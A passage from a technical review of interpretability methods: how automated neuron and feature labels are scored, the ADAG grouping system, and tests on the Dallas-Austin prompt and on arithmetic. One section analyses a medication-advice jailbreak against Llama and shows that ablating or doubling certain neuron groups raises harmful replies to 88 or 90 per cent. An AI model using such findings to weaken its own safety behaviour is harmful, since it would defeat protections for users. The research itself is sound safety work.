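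The researchers give an example of how a wrong label can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The standard score uses five of the excerpts that activate the neuron most, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5 per cent, so the label can get a perfect score the other 99.5 per cent of the time. A test that generates sentences from the label would include "2001" in about half of them and reveal the mistake at once. Generative accuracy, which Han and colleagues measured for SAGE, works the same way, and GPT-5's one-shot labels also did poorly on it.

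### From activity to causal role

A neuron can be active on years without the model using it to reason about years. The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model relies on a neuron in this way. If it does, copying the neuron's value from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001.

Because a model may spread a concept over many neurons, the researchers patched groups of them. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how closely GPT-4's labels tied them to a concept, such as numbers or locations, and patched a growing share of them. The tasks included converting units, changing verb tense and naming capitals. On most tasks, patching neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as patching neurons chosen at random, though the labels did better than chance for numbers. Patching neurons chosen directly for being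 active on the relevant words changed the answer far more often on every task. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of these neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. The researchers found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

These results show that the labels were a poor guide to which neurons the model depends on. The labels could still be right about when neurons are active, since a neuron could carry a small share of a concept and have no visible effect on its own. To claim that a label also describes a component's causal role, meaning what would change if the component were different, researchers need evidence from interventions.

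Sparse features have the same problem. Zhang and Wang describe two features from an autoencoder trained on the small open model Pythia-160M. One is active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They had 316 and 57 activations in the sample, with only 7 in common. The researchers then added equal amounts of each feature's output vector at positions where neither was active. Over 18 prompts, this raised the logit for "aim" by an average of 0.56 for one feature and 0.61 for the other, and the two sets of effects were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.94, where 1 is the maximum). Labels about articles and possessives would be correct but misleading, because the two features do largely the same job. About a fifth of feature pairs with similar output vectors are, like this pair, active at mostly separate positions.

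### High scores from random networks

If a high score showed that a feature reflected something the model had learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and on several altered copies. In some copies, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. Other copies used the weights from before training began. As a further control, they gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so features had nothing consistent to respond to. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 features from each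 autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The scores of trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models, and in earlier work on one-layer models, label scores separated the two well.

Features from a random network can have high-scoring labels because the network still turns the same token into the same vector every time, and an autoencoder can find that vector. Many of these features were active on one word, such as "papers" or "small", so a label that names the word is accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained network, as features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. Only the trained network had features that were active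 on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

So the labels for random networks need not be false, and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more in trained networks. Their paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the later title places the fault more clearly with the metrics. Given their result, a high average score can't be used as evidence of learned computation, because the average can come largely from features that repeat the input words, which someone reading a graph can already see.

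One objection is that an earlier study of chess-playing models found autoencoders considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is unusual because rare words correspond to concepts, so the input already has the sparse structure an autoencoder is designed to find. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

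In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, but held parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. In the version that did best, each feature's output direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. Its labels had an average detection score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. It also scored about the same as the normal one (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of editing one fact without changing related ones, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language its people speak.

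That version was only partly random. Its encoder, which determines when a feature is active, trained freely, and a detection score depends only on when a feature is active. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 per cent of features had labels that scored above 0.7. Label scores therefore respond to damage to the encoder, but they provide little information about the output directions, which determine what a feature does to the model. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They did not test transcoders, which supply the nodes in most attribution graphs.

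### One neuron, several meanings

A label can also depend on which collection of text the explainer was shown. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, listed the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

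Each set of top sentences, those that activate a neuron most strongly, looks like good evidence for a label. Pairs of annotators read the top ten sentences for 25 neurons, with each set of ten drawn from one of four datasets, without knowing whether the sentences were top or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, compared with 14 per cent of random sets of sentences. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Annotators also found patterns 82 per cent of the time for random directions in the same layer, which do not correspond to any neuron.

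Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between datasets. Some patterns held in all four datasets. For a small share of neurons and words, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose.

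Scoring a label on unseen text from the same collection does not solve this problem. A label about songs, written from Quora questions, might score well on other Quora questions but poorly on text from other sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, which takes little extra work. Their experiment used raw neurons and a single vector for each sentence, so the figures may not apply to sparse features. Even so, most tests of feature labels still draw all their text from one corpus.

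Even within one corpus, the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed neurons one at a time from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 0.2 per cent of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for about 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent. One neuron activated strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like animals.

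Their remedy is a label with several weighted parts, fitted to the whole range of activation. For the snow neuron, the formula begins

predicted activation = 2.78 × P(snowmobile) + 2.60 × P(ski) + 1.97 × P(sled) + …

where P is the probability that the image contains the concept. A search adds concepts, up to ten, for as long as each one improves the prediction enough. When Oikarinen and Weng put the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones, their labels scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. They also used different models to write and to test the labels, so that a shared misunderstanding would not raise the score. The method needs a reliable estimate of whether each concept is present, which is easier to get for objects in photographs than for the roles words play in a sentence.

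### When careful labels score worse

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from human experts with labels from two automatic methods. One was Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the one-shot method of Paulo and colleagues. The other was an agent that could write test sentences, steer the model, and score and revise its own labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automatic labels and did the scoring.

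They first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They wanted each label to be short, cover most of the feature's activity (including the weaker part), have clear limits and mention any effect on the output. Nineteen labels (38 per cent) failed by those standards.

| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | a list of tokens that missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
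| Describes inputs although the feature is mainly about the output | 7 | a feature that anticipates words to do with applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "short substrings", for tokens that end in "u" |
| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words where 14 would do |

The experts then labelled 27 features, using Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model.

| Label writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
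|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The post's summary reports scores of 58 per cent for the experts, 82 for the agent and 84 for Delphi. The experts' 58 is a detection score, but the other two figures are averages over three measures. The experts' average on those measures was 68 per cent, which is still clearly worse. Almost all of the gap comes from detection and fuzzing, in which a language model has to apply the label. The three methods score nearly the same on the embedding measure, which compares the label with passages by turning both into vectors.

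A more informative label can score lower than a less informative one. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The expert's label, which specified the word in the phrase that activates the feature and added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent. For a feature that predicts words about applications, the expert's label described this effect and scored 55 per cent, while Delphi's label described the inputs and scored 85.5 per cent.

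The agent had tools for finding such effects but rarely used them, because doing so didn't raise its score. On one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its label 45 times seeking a 2 per cent improvement. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of label and keeping the one that scored highest.

### Labels, features or the metric

Parkhamchuk and Payne read their result as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the label scores, because many features cannot be described cleanly in one sentence. One part of their data supports this. The best label from any method averaged 91.6 per cent for features with at least half their activity on a single token, compared with 76.7 per cent for the features whose activity was most spread out. However, each group contains only five features.

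The experts' low scores suggest a problem with the metric instead. If only the features held scores down, careful labels should score about as well as careless ones, but the experts' labels scored 27 points lower on detection. However, the judgement that the experts' labels were better rests on the researchers' own criteria and manual tests. The comparison is also worth repeating with a stronger scorer than Haiku, which may have failed to apply the labels' qualifications. For the seven features that are mainly about the output, the labels are at fault, because a simple description exists but Delphi does not use the evidence for it.

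One way to evaluate features separately from their labels is to leave the labels out. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a person or a language model five short passages. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it at all. They mark the active tokens in the four and random tokens in the intruder. Anyone who can see what the four have in common can find the intruder, even if they can't describe it. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time.

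The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from SmolLM2, a very small language model, and averaged 65 per cent. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with theirs, though it generally scored lower. So most of these features had a pattern that people could recognise. When a label for such a feature scores badly, the label or the scoring is more likely to be at fault than the feature.

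Intruder detection can also test whether a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the same feature, one of them at a different strength from the rest. When four passages came from the top tenth of the feature's range and one from the bottom tenth, the model picked out the odd one 51 per cent of the time. If features stood for one concept that is either present or absent, the model would have had to guess, and would have been right about 20 per cent of the time. A single short label will therefore miss part of the meaning of many features.

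The method produces no label and does not show how a feature affects the output, which limits its use for reading a graph. It would presumably also give high scores to the single-word features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks.

Testing features one at a time cannot reveal near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang's audit counted these as pairs of features with closely aligned output directions. In the typical autoencoder, the quarter of features with the largest share of activation had 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates. Pruning tends to keep these features, so a graph may show several nodes with different labels that do the same job. Zhang and Wang recommend checking the strongest features separately before using an autoencoder for circuit tracing. The drop in label scores they found for those features was not significant in two of the seven designs. One of the two was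 JumpReLU, the activation function in Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, though the training settings may explain that.

### A wrong label in the Dallas graph

An explanation of a graph usually follows a chain of nodes, so several labels must all be right. Of Delphi's 50 labels, 16 misdescribed their features. The other 68 per cent did not, though three of them were hard to read. At that rate, if errors were independent, all three labels in a chain such as Texas, "say a capital", "say Austin" would be right about 31 per cent of the time (0.68³). This figure is rough because the 50 features came from one layer of one model, and because the other features in a supernode can show that a label is wrong.

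Suppose that only the last label in the chain is wrong. On the Dallas prompt, the "say Austin" features are active on "is". An explainer given only the texts that activate these features might label them "forms of 'to be' in statements about places", and this label could well get a good detection score. A reader would then report that the model recognises Dallas, works out that the state is Texas, checks that the sentence is a statement about a place, and answers "Austin". This account replaces the step that selects the answer with a grammatical check, so it has no component that selects Austin over Houston.

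The graph would not reveal the mistake, because neither its edges nor its coverage scores depend on the labels. Ablating the group would not reveal it either, because "Austin" should become less likely under both labels, and it would.

A prompt about Oakland, where the correct answer is "Sacramento", would distinguish the two explanations. If the group detects statements about places, it should be active on that prompt too, and suppressing it should make "Sacramento" less likely. If the group instead promotes "Austin", it should be inactive, and suppressing it should change nothing.

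## ADAG: grouping neurons by what drives them and what they change

A label based only on the texts that activate a component can miss what the component does to the output, as with the mislabelled "say Austin" group. In April 2026, Arora and colleagues at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce released ADAG, a system that gives each group of neurons two descriptions, one of the input tokens that drive it and one of the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. ADAG also forms the groups automatically, which researchers had mostly done by hand.

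The system takes a set of related prompts and works in four stages.

1. Trace each prompt and keep the MLP neurons whose attribution scores exceed the threshold.
2. For each neuron on each prompt, estimate how much each input token contributed to its activation and how much it contributed to each likely output token. These two lists of numbers are the neuron's attribution profile.
3. Group neurons with similar profiles into supernodes.
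4. Have language models describe what drives each supernode and what it changes, score the descriptions, and condense the best ones into a label of one to three words.

### Attribution profiles

For a neuron with activation m, the two halves of the profile are

input attribution to token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output contribution to candidate j = m × ∂y_j/∂m

where x_i is the vector that represents token i when it enters the model, and y_j is the logit of candidate j, one of the five most likely next tokens. Both gradients come from the model with its nonlinear parts frozen, as in the tracing stage.

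Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the word "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, with 1.5 coming from "Dallas" and 0.5 from "capital". Suppose also that raising the activation by 1 would raise the logit for "Austin" by 0.4 and lower the logit for "Texas" by 0.1. Multiplying these effects by the activation gives output contributions of 0.8 for "Austin" and −0.2 for "Texas". An explainer given only the positions where the neuron was active might write a label about the word "is". The profile shows that the neuron depends on "Dallas" and promotes "Austin".

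### Why the nearby text is not enough

Labels are usually based on activating texts and the logit lens. Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence has a "locality bias", because relying on it means assuming that what happens at or near the active token is enough to describe the component. But a neuron may depend on a word much earlier in the text or affect a word much later.

They tested the first possibility on 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They cut 1,000 web documents to 128 tokens each, found the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron in either direction, and computed the input attributions. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. To test the second, they took 100 documents and found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct next token in each document. In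 the first layer, more than half of these neurons were at an earlier position than the one where the model made its prediction.

These results exclude the marker that begins every text. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to that marker, probably because attention heads often default to it when there is nothing else to attend to. ADAG also leaves the marker out of its profiles, so a late neuron's profile covers only the smaller part of that neuron's attribution. The experiment also doesn't show that profiles lead to better labels, and Arora and colleagues report no comparison between labels written from profiles and labels written from activating texts.

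*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that circuit information improves the labels of transcoder features. Its system, CircuitLens, finds the earlier tokens that contributed most to a feature's activation through attention heads, and hides the rest of the text from the explainer. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was active on words with no clear common theme. The contributing tokens showed that each word referred to something the text had already mentioned, or followed a word such as "the" or "this". CircuitLens also records which generated tokens a feature influenced. A feature in layer 21 was active on "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect was to produce phrases such as "based on" and "the basis of". Far fewer of the circuit-based labels were extremely unclear, judged by whether a language model could use them to write sentences that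 activated the feature.

### Measuring whether two neurons do the same job

ADAG compares two neurons on every prompt where both survived pruning. It computes the cosine similarity of their input attributions and, separately, of their output contributions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. ADAG sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

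similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

where a is the similarity of the inputs and c that of the outputs. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.6, the result is 1.08 / 1.5, or 0.72. If a is 0.9 and c is −0.8, then c becomes 0 and so does the result.

The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. This matters because two neurons may both respond to "Dallas" while one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. If they were in the same supernode, their effects would partly cancel when a researcher steered it. An ordinary average can hide this conflict, since similarities of 0.9 and −0.3 average to 0.3, which suggests a mild resemblance.

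ADAG then averages the result over the prompts the two neurons share. If they share none, their similarity is zero. Two neurons that appear together on one prompt can therefore look as similar as two that agree on all 50. This probably helps explain why many of ADAG's groups for state capitals belong to a single city, such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids".

Averaging also assumes that a neuron does much the same thing on every prompt. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that this is often untrue of transcoder features. Their method, CircuitLens, takes the texts that activate a feature and groups them by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation. Features in layer 7 had an average of 4.5 groups, compared with 1.05 in the first layer. CircuitLens labels each group separately and then merges the labels, whereas ADAG puts each neuron in one group for all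 prompts.

### From similarities to supernodes

The next step, spectral clustering, treats the neurons as points in a network in which similar neurons have strong links. The aim is to divide the network where the links are weak. From the table of similarities A, ADAG computes the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's total similarity to the others. If the network consisted of k groups with no links between them, L would have exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero, and the corresponding eigenvectors would show which neurons belonged to which group. Real groups are linked, so the separation is only approximate. ADAG takes the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues, uses their entries as coordinates for each neuron, and groups neurons with nearby coordinates by a standard method called k-means.

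A person has to choose k, the number of groups. Arora and colleagues used 64 for state capitals, 20 for medical advice and 256 for arithmetic, but gave no rule for choosing. They also had no agreed definition of a good supernode, so they proposed three measures of quality.

The first measure is the silhouette score. For each neuron, let p be its average distance from the other members of its group and q its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. The score is (q − p) divided by the larger of the two. A neuron with p = 0.4 and q = 0.5 gets 0.2. A negative score means the neuron lies closer on average to another group than to its own. The second measure is how much the groups vary in size, calculated as the standard deviation of group size divided by the mean. The third is the share of neuron pairs within a group whose output contributions have opposite signs on every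 candidate token.

The table gives results for 64 groups on the state-capitals prompts.

| Method | Silhouette (higher is better) | Variation in size (lower is better) | Opposed pairs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG: harmonic mean | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| The same, without dividing by D | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| K-means directly on the profiles | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

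ADAG's groups are clearly better than those from k-means, which vary enormously in size and often mix neurons with opposite effects. ADAG's advantage over the ordinary mean is smaller. Its groups have a low share of pairs of neurons with opposite effects partly because its formula gives such pairs a similarity of zero.

A silhouette score of 0.19 is low in absolute terms. With 16 groups it was only 0.07, so many neurons were almost as close to another group as to their own. The groups can still be useful, but their boundaries are partly arbitrary, and a different k could move many neurons to other groups. Arora and colleagues had hand-made groups for the Dallas prompt, but they don't report how closely ADAG's groups match those.

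### Two descriptions and a short label

ADAG averages the profiles of all the neurons in a supernode and passes the input and output halves to different explainers. For the inputs, it highlights the tokens with high attribution in each prompt and gives the prompts to a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Transluce had already trained to describe neurons. A second Llama model acts as the simulator. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a description based on the prompts, their candidate next tokens, and the group's contribution to each token, rescaled to a whole number from −10 to 10. Another call to Haiku then predicts those numbers from the description.

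As in the original method for neurons, the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. ADAG generates 20 candidates for each half and keeps the one that scores highest. Claude Opus 4.6 then reads the chosen descriptions for all the groups and gives each group a short label. If a group mainly suppresses tokens, its label takes the form "not[southern capitals]".

The appendix gives the full descriptions, and many of the input descriptions are poor. The one for the "Dallas Texas" group lists "hard drinks", "Dallas", "visited" and "Virginia Beach" as examples of places. A group that promotes "Tallahassee" and "Florida" is described as responding to Tucson, Cedar and Birmingham. The short labels are easier to read, partly because Opus can combine a group's input and output descriptions and is usually given example prompts as well.

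No test covers the short labels that readers see in the graph. The appendix gives two sets of labels for the same groups, and some differ. For example, one group is labelled "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in the other, and another is labelled first "western state capitals" and then "Montana capitals". The instructions to Opus include a worked example in which a group that responds to "Dallas" and promotes Texan words gets the label "Texas". The label "Dallas Texas" is therefore weak evidence that the system can find such a description unaided.

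### The comparison with a human expert

Arora and colleagues gave an expert the same information that the explainers received and asked the expert to describe eight hand-made groups for the Dallas prompt. They scored the expert's and the explainers' descriptions with the same simulators.

| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
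| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that the models are about as good as the expert at describing inputs (an average of 0.774 against 0.779) and "vastly better" at describing outputs (0.812 against 0.648). However, the model's score for each group is the best of 20 attempts, while the expert appears to have made only one. On inputs, the model's average attempt must have scored below the expert, since even its best attempts scored slightly lower on average. If the scores of 20 equally good descriptions varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would be about 0.19 above the average, which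 is more than the gap on outputs. Some of the variation surely reflects real differences in quality, but measuring how much would require scores on new prompts. Arora and colleagues report "substantial gains" in the input scores from writing 20 candidates rather than five. They also tried ten settings for highlighting tokens and kept the one with the best scores.

The candidates also appear to be scored on the same prompts the explainer used to write them. The paper says that the correlation covers all the prompts, and it mentions no held-out set. The expert's descriptions had the same advantage, but the models could include the numbers that the simulator has to predict, which a person probably wouldn't do. At least eight of the 64 output descriptions for ADAG's own groups contain some of these numbers. One says that the group suppresses "Indianapolis" (−8), "Indiana" (−10), "Kentucky" (−3),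 "Tennessee" (−1) and "Kansas" (−1). Given that description, the simulator can copy the answers for those tokens. The appendix doesn't include the models' descriptions of the eight hand-made groups, but if those also contain such numbers, their output scores partly measure copying. Writing the descriptions from 40 of the 50 questions and scoring them on the other ten would have removed most of this advantage.

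The hand-made groups are also easier to describe than a typical supernode. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces 257 neurons for the Dallas prompt, picks out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorts them into six groups. ADAG's comparison uses those six group names and adds "location" and "say a location". The appendix gives descriptions but no scores for the 64 groups that ADAG formed itself.

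The expert's low scores on outputs may also be due more to the simulator than to the descriptions. Labels from Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts also scored well below automatic labels when a language model had to apply them. So ADAG's comparison is reasonable evidence that a model can write usable descriptions of clean groups, but not that it describes them better than an expert.

### Removing groups on the Dallas prompt

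Ablation gives stronger evidence because the descriptions were written without using its effects on the output. Without ablation, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Arora and colleagues set the neurons in each of the 25 groups in the Dallas circuit to zero, one group at a time. In 22 cases, "Austin" stayed between 94 and 99 per cent. Removing "capital city first token" made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4 per cent. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent and "Atlanta" to 11.8 per cent. These results would be expected if the model first computes the state and then its capital, as people had concluded from reading the graph by hand.

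Groups of neurons may be a better target for this kind of test than single components. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that steering one transcoder feature rarely changed the output in the way its label implied, whichever method had produced the label. They suggest that other features can compensate for the steered one, and that future tests should intervene on groups or whole circuits. But steering a single neuron is sometimes enough, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where steering one "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

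The appendix reports the same ablations on questions about Los Angeles and Savannah. Removing the "capital city first token" group again made the state the top answer, with 87.1 per cent for "California" and 96.5 per cent for "Georgia". This is the best-supported label in the paper, because removing the group has the same effect on three different prompts.

The labels for individual places worked less well. Removing the "Georgia Savannah" group cut the probability of "Atlanta" to 5.5 per cent, from a baseline of about 34 per cent estimated from the groups whose removal had no visible effect. But removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1 per cent, so the model didn't depend on that group the way it depended on "Dallas Texas".

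Removing a group can have the effect its label implies on one prompt and the opposite effect on another. When the researchers removed "not[southern capitals]" from the Dallas prompt, "Austin" rose to 98.4 per cent, which they cite as a match with the label. On the Savannah prompt, the same intervention lowered "Atlanta" to 26.6 per cent and raised "Georgia". Opus introduced the error in the label when it shortened a more accurate description, in which the group suppresses the names of southern states as well as their capitals.

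### What makes a harmful-advice prompt work

Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. They had no hand analysis of this prompt, which Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce had found earlier by automatic search. In it, an impatient user asks for advice about medication that they can't identify, and Llama sometimes gives harmful advice. Chowdhury and colleagues also wrote 150 variants with similar meanings, whose success rates ranged from 0 to 88.5 per cent.

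ADAG traced the neurons active just before the model's reply on all the variants and put them into 20 groups. The researchers removed or doubled each group on the original prompt and generated 50 replies each time. Claude Haiku judged whether each reply was harmful and, separately, whether it was coherent. The figures below have standard errors of up to about six percentage points.

| Group and label | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled | Incoherent when removed | Incoherent when doubled |
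|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| C3: pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| C9: ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| C16: urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| C8: medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% |
| C10: safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% | 12% | 24% |

The starting rate of 28 per cent isn't comparable with the 5.5 per cent that Chowdhury and colleagues reported for the same prompt, because the ADAG paper used a different judge and different instructions.

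The effects of C3 and C9 are too large to be due to chance, even allowing for the 40 interventions tried. C3 has 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" and appear to steer the model towards caution. C9 has 23 that respond to the user's complaint about earlier advice and appear to steer the model away from it. Some of the damage from removing C3 is less specific, since 21 per cent of the replies without it were incoherent. As 88 per cent were harmful, at least 9 per cent must have been both.

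The variants provide a second check. The success rates that Chowdhury and colleagues had measured tended to be lower on prompts where C3 had more influence on the output (a correlation of −0.70) and higher on prompts where C9 did (+0.71). ADAG didn't use the success rates to form or describe the groups, so in this respect they were held-out data. But correlation alone isn't a reliable guide to a group's role. The strongest correlation, +0.74, was for a group called "advice safety refusal", and harmful replies became more common both when the researchers removed that group and when they doubled it.

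The same thing happened with ten of the 20 groups. Either almost any disturbance makes the model less cautious on this prompt, or the 50 replies without an intervention happened to include unusually few harmful ones. Intervening on random sets of neurons of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. A modest change after steering one of the other groups is therefore weak evidence about that group's role.

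Several labels suggest the opposite of the observed effect. C8 was labelled as deflecting unsafe requests, so removing it should have made harmful replies more common, but they disappeared. Doubling a "safety refusal trigger" should have increased refusals, but the rate of harmful replies rose from 28 to 66 per cent.

C16 has 51 neurons, more than any other group. Its label is "urgent medication reminders" in the results table and "medical pronouns" in the text. Removing the group eliminated harmful replies, but it may not contain the cause of the jailbreak. Arora and colleagues point out that it depends mainly on the last token before the reply, and say that it seems to be responsible for following instructions in general, which would make both labels wrong.

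This kind of mistake is likely because all 150 prompt variants are about medication, so an explainer can't distinguish neurons for medical requests from neurons for requests of any kind. Adding unrelated prompts to the set, or removing C16 while the model processes a request for a recipe, would show the difference. Sorting more than 400 neurons into only 20 groups may also have contributed. ADAG may have combined neurons that a larger number of groups would have separated.

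### Arithmetic and a larger model

Addition allows a more thorough check of the labels, because the prompts can cover every case. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in about six hours on four graphics processors, and divided the neurons into 256 groups. They plotted each group's attribution score against the two numbers being added. The group "sums near 42" mattered mainly when the answer was near 40 or 140, so its label is right but incomplete. The group "correct even operand sums" mattered whenever the answer was even, including when both numbers were odd.

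For 18 + 24, removing or doubling any one of the 57 groups in the circuit left 42 as the top answer. This fits earlier evidence that Llama adds by combining many rough rules, since other rules could make up for a missing one. The changes in probability support some labels and contradict others. Removing the "even" group made the odd numbers 41 and 43 the most likely wrong answers after 18. But removing "first operand echo", whose label suggests that it promotes 18, raised the probability of 18 from about 7 per cent to 24 per cent, and doubling it reduced the probability to 0.3 per cent. The group therefore seems to stop the model from repeating the first number. Four other groups share the label "not[correct sums]", so a reader can't tell from the label how they differ.

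The researchers also ran ADAG on Qwen3 32B, Alibaba's open model, which has about four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. No specially trained explainer existed for it, so Claude Haiku described the inputs as well. They found the circuit for the Dallas prompt cleaner than Llama's, with only two of its 16 groups having a large effect. Removing "Austin Dallas capital" cut "Austin" from nearly 100 per cent to 2.6 per cent, and the model mostly began its answer with "O", presumably for Oklahoma City, or with "S" or "Sac". Removing "Sacramento S-capitals" cut it to 1.0 per cent, and the model produced formatting marks or words such as "City" instead. Arora and colleagues describe this second group as a broad one for capitals, although its label names only Sacramento, which is not the answer to this question.

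### The edges have weights but no explanations

ADAG describes supernodes but not the connections between them. For each pair of neurons, it computes a weight that estimates direct influence, as in other attribution graphs. For the Dallas prompt, the paper shows the 50 strongest edges between supernodes and hides any supernode that has none of these edges. It gives no formula for combining the weights between neurons into one weight between supernodes.

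*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* provides the evidence that such weights are informative. The researchers had Llama choose between singular and plural verbs, and removed the weakest edges among the 1,000 most important neurons. With about 100,000 edges left, the circuit kept over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb. This result supports the weights as a whole on a grammar task, but doesn't show that any single edge in the Dallas graph is correct.

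The ablations don't test the edges either, because they measure only the final answer. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group makes "Austin" less likely whether the group acts through "capital city first token" or promotes "Austin" directly. To distinguish the two routes, a researcher would remove the first group and measure the activation of the second, then repeat the ablation with the second group held at its normal value. If the probability of "Austin" then barely fell, most of the first group's effect would pass through the second.

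## Grouping features by their written descriptions, and searching many graphs

ADAG groups neurons by calculation and uses language models only to describe the result. Patel and colleagues instead have GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, describe every feature in a graph and then sort the descriptions into supernodes, without calculating how similar the features are. This costs roughly 5 to 60 cents a graph. They study Gemma-2-2B, using transcoders that each replace one MLP layer.

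### Describing, then sorting

To describe a feature, GPT-5 mini gets the prompt, some excerpts that strongly activate the feature, and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It is told to distinguish features that represent a concept from features that promote one, and to label the second kind "say X" only if the evidence is consistent. On the Dallas prompt, one feature activates on words such as "in" and "from" before place names, and promotes "Washington" and "Beijing". GPT-5 mini labels it "say capital city". One-shot labels sometimes miss the distinction between representing a concept and promoting it.

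The sorting takes three passes.

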